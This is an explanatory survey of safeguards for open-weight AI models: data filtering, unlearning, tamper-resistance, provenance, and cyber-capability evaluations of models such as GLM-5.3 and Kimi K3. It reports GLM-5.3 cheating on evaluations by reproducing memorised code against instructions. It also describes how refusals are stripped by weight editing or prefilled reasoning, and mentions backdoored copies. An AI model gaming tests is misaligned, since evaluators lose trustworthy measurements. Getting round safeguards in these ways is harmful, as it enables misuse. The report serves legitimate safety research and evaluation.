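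| Copy with a hidden backdoor, offered as the original | Misleading | Finds the link but not the backdoor | Identifies the original but not the backdoor | Exposes the change |
| New model trained on the original's answers | Help only if the uploader declares it | No link | Usually absent | Doesn't match |

A model with a valid signature can still be unsafe. The signature will match even if the publisher planted a backdoor or unknowingly trained the model on contaminated data. Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance covers 30 types of risk in five categories, and signing addresses only a few. The companies also advise organisations to watch for new variants and changes to the sites that distribute them, and to keep filters, access limits and human oversight that they can update faster than a model's weights.

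They recommend that organisations record a missing signature as an open risk. This will affect many users of large models, because the compressed versions that fit on affordable hardware often come from repackagers, and the original developer's signature can't cover them. A repackager could sign its own version and name the exact original file, but users would still have to trust that it had changed nothing else, or repeat the compression themselves and compare the results. NVIDIA may be able to make signing more common, since it also struck a deal to buy Hugging Face, as Stokel-Walker notes.

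## Experiments on safeguards that survive modification

A company can filter requests to a model it hosts because every request passes through its servers. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without those filters, so only a safeguard inside the weights has any chance of lasting. The usual one is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training undoes it.

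Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are more tamper-resistant, meaning that they withstand more training or editing before they fail. They measure this resistance by the tokens, money or training steps needed to make a safeguard fail. A training step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples. Casper and colleagues think enough training on enough data can defeat any safeguard. The practical aim is to make removal so laborious that fewer people manage it.

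### Five classes of safeguard

Casper and colleagues' March 2026 review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* sorts technical safeguards for open-weight models into five classes and lists 16 open problems across them.

| Class | What the developer does | One of the open problems |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Removes hazardous material before training | Whether this works for skills with both harmful and protective uses |
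| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | Trains the model to lose a capability and not regain it | How to make the loss last without damaging other abilities |
| Tampering evaluations | Modifies the model before release to see how dangerous it could become | Which modifications to test, since nobody can test them all |
| Staged deployment | Gives limited access before publishing the weights | Whether outsiders could reconstruct the parts held back |
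| Provenance and forensics | Makes copies easier to identify | How to keep watermarks detectable after common modifications |

Only data curation and tamper-resistant training change what a downloaded model can do. Tampering evaluations inform the decision to release a model, staged deployment postpones the release, and provenance methods help people recognise copies afterwards.

Some forms of staged deployment would let people use a model on their own machines without giving them all of it. For example, a developer could keep a few of the network's layers on its servers. The servers and the user's machine would then have to exchange data for every token, which is slow, and attackers can already reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. A developer could also release a model in encrypted form, but Casper and colleagues report that this is practical only for models with tens of millions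 of parameters.

### Filtering the training data

A model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing hazardous biology from that text would make it hard to teach a model the subject later. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only the filtering and the safeguards added afterwards.

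Their filter had two stages. The first searched every training document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. More than 91% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked whether each remaining document was really about a hazardous subject. The classifier needed 0.83% as much computing as the training itself, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips.

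The stricter of the two versions did not use the classifier and discarded every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The milder version used the classifier only on the 50 billion tokens of selected material at the end of training, where it cut the share of discarded documents from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier serves to keep harmless biology documents that the word search flags, so a developer who cares little about biology could do without it.

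To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

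The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of further training on biology text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge, but it quickly disabled a safeguard added after pretraining. A company that adapts a model to its own documents could therefore remove that kind of safeguard by accident.

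The models were weak by 2025 standards. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version answered half of the original biology questions correctly, and they did not train any of the models to hold a conversation. The experiment is good evidence that filtering works better than later fixes for models of this size, but a far more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

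Outsiders also need a way to confirm that a developer has filtered its data. Cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained exist, but Casper and colleagues consider them far too expensive for large models. A fully open developer can publish the filtered dataset and let people search it. Publishing the discarded documents as well would be unwise, because someone would need them to undo the filter, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs. Even a fully open developer therefore has a safety reason to keep a small part of its data process private.

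### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model can still use hazardous text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Filtering is therefore less useful for any model that can search the web.

How much it matters that a filtered model can use a search tool depends on what the user could have done without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could read the same papers. However, human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model trained on the subject might have the same advantage over a filtered one. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. If the advantage is large, filtering would still make a model with search less useful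 to a would-be attacker.

Circuit breaking partly addresses this weakness. It trains a finished model so that hazardous subjects scramble its internal processing, and models trained this way answered the questions poorly even when given the abstract. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection, but no combination worked once the researchers both trained a model further and gave it the text.

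Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into toxic answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because facts about a pathogen are precise and come from a few documents, whereas toxicity doesn't depend on particular facts. They also tried training models on false biology, on the theory that false information would be harder to correct than missing information. This brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of hazardous knowledge.

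### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject and as well as before on everything else. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also repeatedly simulates an attempt to restore the capability and adjusts the weights so that the attempt makes less progress. Both methods are attractive because they cost much less than training a new model on filtered data.

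Inventors of tamper-resistant methods often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. According to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers tested such methods, the best lasted only several hundred training steps, and many failed within dozens. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien and colleagues left one well-known method out of their comparison because outside testers had found that it struggled to resist further training and made the model less fluent.

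The gap between inventors' and outsiders' results may be smaller than it looks, because some figures count examples and others count steps. With 16 examples in a batch, as in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, 10,000 examples make 625 steps. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing safeguards, repeats the comparison but gives both figures in steps, which makes the inventors' claims look more exaggerated. The difference in units doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because outsiders have broken several methods that were designed to survive modification.

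One likely cause is that developers design a safeguard against a narrow range of attacks and then test it against similar ones. Another is that training a finished model tends to hide knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training recovers it. Standard tests should at least make claims about safeguards easier to compare. *TamperBench* tests 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering.

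### Newer ways to keep knowledge out

Experiments in 2026 have moved further towards pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. If a page about a football club contains one paragraph about a player's surgery, a document filter has to keep or discard the whole page, while a token filter can remove just the medical text.

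At the largest model size, ordinary training could have matched the token-filtered model's medical performance with less than 1/7,000 of the computing, and the document-filtered model's with about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models that cause most concern are much larger. The token-filtered models were also easier than unfiltered ones to teach to refuse medical questions. This counters a common worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to refuse to discuss it.

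In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained on filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the discarded documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
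|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, suppressing medical knowledge multiplied the training needed to restore it by about 20, while unlearning after training increased the requirement by only half. The side effects were small on general text and larger on biology, as expected for the field closest to medicine.

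The 2.09 million tokens were only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens. The ratios within each study are more informative than a comparison of this total with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well models predicted the next word of medical papers, which partly depends on style, and a model can pick up style quickly. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions. In a longer run, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models did remain worse than document-filtered models at medical questions, although by the end they were no worse than the token-filtered ones.

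Another drawback of filtering for developers is that legitimate researchers lose access to the knowledge too. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to store knowledge of each sensitive subject in a small module that can be removed from the model's large core. Training on virology text, for example, always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the core. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

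One training run can thus produce many versions of a model. With four sensitive subjects, Roland and colleagues used one run in place of five. The stripped models performed much like models trained on filtered data, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and resisted retraining about as well. The resistance test was light, though, using about half a million tokens. The researchers present the method mainly as a way for companies to control access to hosted models. For an open release, a developer could publish the core and keep the virology module on its own servers for vetted laboratories. The published core would then contain no hidden module for users to switch back on.

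### The price of undoing a filter

It is hard to tell from the number of training steps or tokens who could afford to remove a safeguard. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single run of the heaviest training in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Training costs rise roughly in proportion to a model's size, so the same run on a model 100 times larger might cost several thousand dollars. That cost would deter some people acting on impulse but hardly any organised groups.

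Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own experiment on models that process proteins instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict how mutations affect proteins, and developers usually release the weights. Some developers already leave viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The team trained models on data with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

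The filter worked as intended. As model size increased, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins. Further training then restored the lost performance at every size. The cost of this training rose with model size, but even for the largest model it was only $47 to $79.

Neither estimate includes the cost of finding the right data, which may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology test and its related datasets cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect truly dangerous material to be even harder to assemble. Protein data is easier to find because most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data or to the models themselves. They found some support for this, because the models did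 well on a particular family of viruses only when trained on that family.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If determined people can remove a safeguard, a developer needs to know what the model could do without it. Testing the released version can badly understate this. On one set of questions about biological threats, gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, while a modified version scored higher than human experts.

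In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI modified gpt-oss before its release, as a skilled attacker might. They assumed the attacker had a computing budget of at least a million dollars and could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training systems, they removed the model's refusals and made it as capable as possible, once in biology and once in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not release the modified models.

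The researchers used two baselines. The first was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was a set of three open-weight models that were already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin, and it did much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped, and o3 matched or beat the modified model on every test. OpenAI's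 Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company released the gpt-oss weights.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the others. The absolute results could understate the danger, because the researchers had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and an attacker with better ones might get more out of the model. They also considered adding back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out, but left this for future work.

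That filter seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This result may still be consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, whose filters discarded every flagged document, because halving a source leaves half of its material for the model to learn from. Casper and colleagues note that precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit details such as how much data the developer filtered. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the developer also reports what effect the filtering had.

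The study gives developers a workable rule, which is to judge a model by its most dangerous plausible modification rather than by the version they release. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, OpenAI was the only developer of a leading open-weight model to have reported such a test before release. But the argument for releasing gpt-oss rested partly on the models that were already available. If developers kept using this argument, each could add a little to what the last one released until open models reached a dangerous level, without any single release looking like a large step. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The result also applies only to gpt-oss, so a later and much larger model such as Kimi K3 would need its own test.

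### Why cybersecurity is harder than biology

Nearly all the successful experiments concern biology or medicine, where dangerous knowledge consists largely of specific facts in a recognisable set of documents. A developer can remove those documents and still have a model that writes good English and useful software. Even in these fields, dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap, as the damage to the model's knowledge of biology in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment shows.

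Hacking depends much more on general skill. Finding a flaw in a program to repair it involves reading the same code, and reasoning about it in much the same way, as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question for data filtering. A filter could remove articles about famous attacks, but a model that has learned to program from millions of ordinary examples may work out much of the rest. Removing the ordinary examples would make the model much less useful to programmers, who are among its main users.

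OpenAI's results fit this explanation. The gains in biology came mostly from ending the refusals and giving the model a web browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had not refused the test tasks. It usually failed those tasks for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing a tool or abandoning a promising approach too early. Developers are trying to fix these faults to sell better assistants, so a model's hacking ability is likely to rise even if nobody trains it to hack.

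Removable modules may not solve the problem either. Roland and colleagues trained a cybersecurity module on research papers, but the core still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. They then removed the module and measured how well the model predicted such papers. A model could do badly on that measure and still be good at finding flaws in software.

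## Evaluations of what released models can do

In cybersecurity, open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so the difficulty of filtering out hacking skills matters more than it would if they were years behind. In September 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 lagged leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. CAISI also ranked GLM-5.3 above every earlier open-weight model at cybersecurity.

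Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier in cyber capabilities seems to have shrunk. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for two models from 2026. These figures go out of date quickly because developers of both open and frontier models keep releasing new ones. By November, for example, Stokel-Walker had found a copy of Kimi K3.1, the successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3, advertised on Hugging Face as unrestricted.

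### How evaluators calculate a lag

To measure how far an open model lags behind closed ones, an evaluator gives them the same tasks, finds the closed model with the most similar results, and counts the months between the two release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's cybersecurity results resembled those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the lag was about four months. Its results across all subjects resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the overall lag was about six months.

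To combine tests of different difficulty, CAISI uses item response theory, a method psychologists developed for scoring human exams. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and assumes that:

Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Its overall comparison used results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its charts, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model 400 points above it should solve about 91% of them, and a model 200 points above it about 76%.

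This method can compare models that took somewhat different tests, but it reduces each model's results to one score. A model that is excellent at short tasks and poor at long ones could get the same score as one that is mediocre at both.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Approximate lag | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
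| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | All subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attacks | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | AISI |

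All of these lags are measured in hindsight. GLM-5.2 had caught up with February's closed models by June, but that couldn't show how long open models would take to catch up with April's. AISI made this point because two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest increases in hacking ability it had observed.

The starting date also matters. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected defenders of important software. Counting from the announcement shows how quickly other developers catch up technically and better measures how long defenders have to prepare. But most people never had access to Mythos Preview, so an equally capable open model would give them new capabilities.

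### Why the lag depends on the task

AISI's 70 short tasks cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) and cryptography. The easiest need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest need more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier.

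GLM-5.2 did less well on longer attacks. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, which the model has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 on average matched Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the results on short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it doesn't know how to attack the next machine or because it can't sustain a long plan.

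CAISI's results show how much the gap varies between subjects.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
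| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models, so anyone who compared them only on that test would conclude that open models had caught up.

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and by 36 on PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident, so SWE-Bench Verified may overstate GLM-5.2's ability. The gap may also be wider on PortBench because that test is harder. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. PortBench is the better guide to how a model will do on new work, because the model can't have memorised the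 answers.

Measuring the lag in months also leaves out price. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices, on the tasks that both models solved every time. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Claude run. The extra runs would help if success depended partly on luck, but not if DeepSeek's model could never get past a particular step.

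### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 to its own customers on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to CBS News, Moonshot said K3 trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

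The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability and published the results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, for any of the benchmark's 41 flaws. The most capable models did so for 20 on average.

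On the simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step is a better basis for comparison.

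UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation they used was easier than a real attack in some ways, because it had no defenders, did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and was designed to have a route to the end.

The institutes ran only a few tests because of how K3 was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

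### GLM-5.3's scores and who published them

GLM-5.3 followed in August. It is much smaller than K3 but better at hacking, probably because Z.ai trained it to hack. The company had the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Baptista and Chen reported in Reuters two cybersecurity scores that Z.ai published for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, and Z.ai gave 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

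Z.ai benefits from high scores. Its shares rose by more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June as GLM-5.2 attracted attention, according to KrASIA. But the company also published a result on which it was well behind, which makes its figures somewhat more believable.

At the end of September, Anthropic published its own test, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the company's restricted model from April. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance. If the two models are roughly equal, the lag is about four months, which agrees with CAISI's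 estimate.

Anthropic's 12% and Z.ai's 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench are compatible. The benchmark gives a model a faulty version of the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the fault, and asks it to build the most powerful attack it can. A program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. CAISI reports the share of these signs that a model achieves, and Z.ai probably did the same. Anthropic's 12% counts only complete attacks, so an attempt that achieved half of the signs would add nothing to it.

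The success rate is also higher when evaluators count flaws instead of attempts. In an earlier account of ExploitBench, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had taken full control through 21 of the 41 flaws at least once, across two versions of the test. This is consistent with a 14% success rate per attempt, because a model may need several tries at each flaw. For an attacker who can keep trying, the number of flaws matters more than the success rate per attempt.

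Anthropic also used an internal benchmark in which a model has to take control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on none, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. There were too few successes to establish whether Mythos Preview is better than GLM-5.3.

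Anthropic's researchers then worked with the models on real software in an isolated setting. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two flaws that were already public into a working attack. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions show what is possible with expert help, but not how often a beginner would succeed.

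Anthropic sells closed models, is considering a stock market listing and campaigns for AI regulation, so it has reasons to emphasise the dangers of a competitor's open release. Z.ai has different interests, but it also gains if GLM-5.3 appears as good at hacking as Anthropic's best models. Agreement between the two companies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they wanted opposite results.

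CAISI's estimate is better evidence, although CAISI is part of a government competing with China in AI. CAISI published the methods it used for GLM-5.2, and AISI reached the same four-month figure for that model on its own short tasks.

Irregular, an AI security firm, also tested both GLM models. Companies that fear AI attacks are potential customers, so it too has an interest in alarming results. Even so, its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, though it often completed the first stages. GLM-5.3 solved three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

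OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The scenarios weren't identical, so the two results can't be used to estimate how long open models lag. But the difference is large, and it suggests that open models remain further behind on long attacks than the near-tie on ExploitBench implies.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which let it reach correct answers by breaking the rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this happened in evaluations separate from the attack scenarios. The finding therefore doesn't cast direct doubt on the three successes, but it is a reason for caution about any test based on published flaws, including ExploitBench, because a model may remember an attack that someone has already written.

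### What the models refuse to do

A model's capabilities are less of a concern if it refuses harmful requests. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. SaferAI judged the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in those fields. SaferAI has no competing model to sell, but it exists because of concern about AI risk.

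CAISI's results were more mixed. It wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But the model never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, in which it builds an attack over as many as 300 turns and no malicious purpose is stated. An attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the reason for the request. Refusing all such work, however, would frustrate security staff, who build test attacks to check their own systems.

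GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The results therefore don't establish that the answers would help anyone make a weapon.

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. A deceptive prompt worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning, so that it continued as if it had already agreed to help, worked 92% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude with its normal safeguards.

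### Why a score for the released model is a lower bound

A test of a released model shows the minimum a determined user could get from it. A modified version may do more, most clearly because users can remove refusals. When Anthropic edited GLM-5.3's weights to do this, the model's refusal rate fell to 6%, and it could still do most of its normal tasks. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

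Removing refusals mostly affects what a model is willing to do, but users can also make a model more capable by connecting it to better software. Tencent built a system in which several AI agents divide the work of studying a program, constructing an attack and checking that it works. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that the system solved 1,278 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, or 84.8%, using GLM-5.2. That is slightly above the score Z.ai later reported for the newer GLM-5.3. The system had already reached 84.0% with the older GLM-5.1.

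Tencent was reporting on its own product, and the two companies may have run the test differently. Still, replacing the model with a newer one raised the score by less than a point, so much of the performance probably came from the surrounding software. Similarly, in Anthropic's account of ExploitBench, the only model besides Mythos Preview to take full control of a target did so with the help of a proprietary system. Most government tests use a simpler, standard agent to compare models fairly. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to maximize open models' performance and probably underestimated them slightly.

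Further training is the third way to get more out of a model. Z.ai improved its model's hacking ability by training it on practice tasks, and anyone with the weights, suitable tasks and enough hardware could train it further. OpenAI trained gpt-oss in a similar way for its worst-case study, although this barely improved the model's cybersecurity performance.

The lower bound applies only to the best modified version of a model. A copy of GLM-5.3 compressed to fit on a desktop computer will probably be worse at hacking than the version Anthropic tested. The bound also concerns ability on the test rather than damage to real networks, which have defenders and alarms. If a model has memorised the answers, its score may be higher than its real ability, and then the score isn't a lower bound.

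### Hosted and downloaded copies

Many people test open-weight models through a hosting service, and the results may not hold for downloaded copies. A host can filter requests, add its own instructions or run a compressed version of the model. If a hosted model refuses a request, the refusal may come from a filter that the downloaded files don't contain.

CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on servers it controlled, without extra filters. It warns that tests through Z.ai's own service could give different results, especially for safeguards. CAISI used the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. To check that it had set the model up correctly, it reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

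Small details of the setup can affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Its ExploitBench score was 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in the later comparison with Kimi K3, a larger difference than the first report's margin of error would suggest. A gap of two or three points between models tested by different evaluators is therefore very weak evidence that one is more capable.

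The Kimi K3 assessment first appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, so the institutes presumably tested a hosted copy. K3 attempted every attack they asked for, so a filter probably did not restrict it. People who run K3 themselves may not get the same abilities, because they may have to compress it heavily.

### RAND's review of 37 model families

Developers are in the best position to test modified versions of their models because they can do it before anyone else has the weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that few developers do the testing it describes as necessary. It argues that existing evaluation practices, which developers largely designed for closed models, don't account for the distinct risks of open weights, and it proposes four "proportional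 evaluation" approaches, numbered PE1 to PE4.

The researchers then systematically reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family had been evaluated using all four approaches, and most had been evaluated using none of them.

RAND is a nonprofit with no model to sell, but its researchers both wrote and applied the standard. They published it in May 2026, after all 37 families had come out, so developers weren't ignoring an established rule. The finding shows how far common practice was from what these researchers recommend. It doesn't measure danger, since a small model with no hazardous abilities could miss all four approaches.

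The review also ended before Z.ai and Moonshot released GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, the models for which such tests matter most. Anthropic published results for an edited version of GLM-5.3, but about a month after Z.ai had released the weights, too late to affect the release decision.

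## Records of misuse, defence and withdrawal after release

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Axios reported that when Z.ai launched the model on 14 August 2026, it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to test it and strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai wrote in the model card that this ability had developed faster than the company expected. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend its score for exploiting them to more than double.

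### GLM-5.3 from launch to removal

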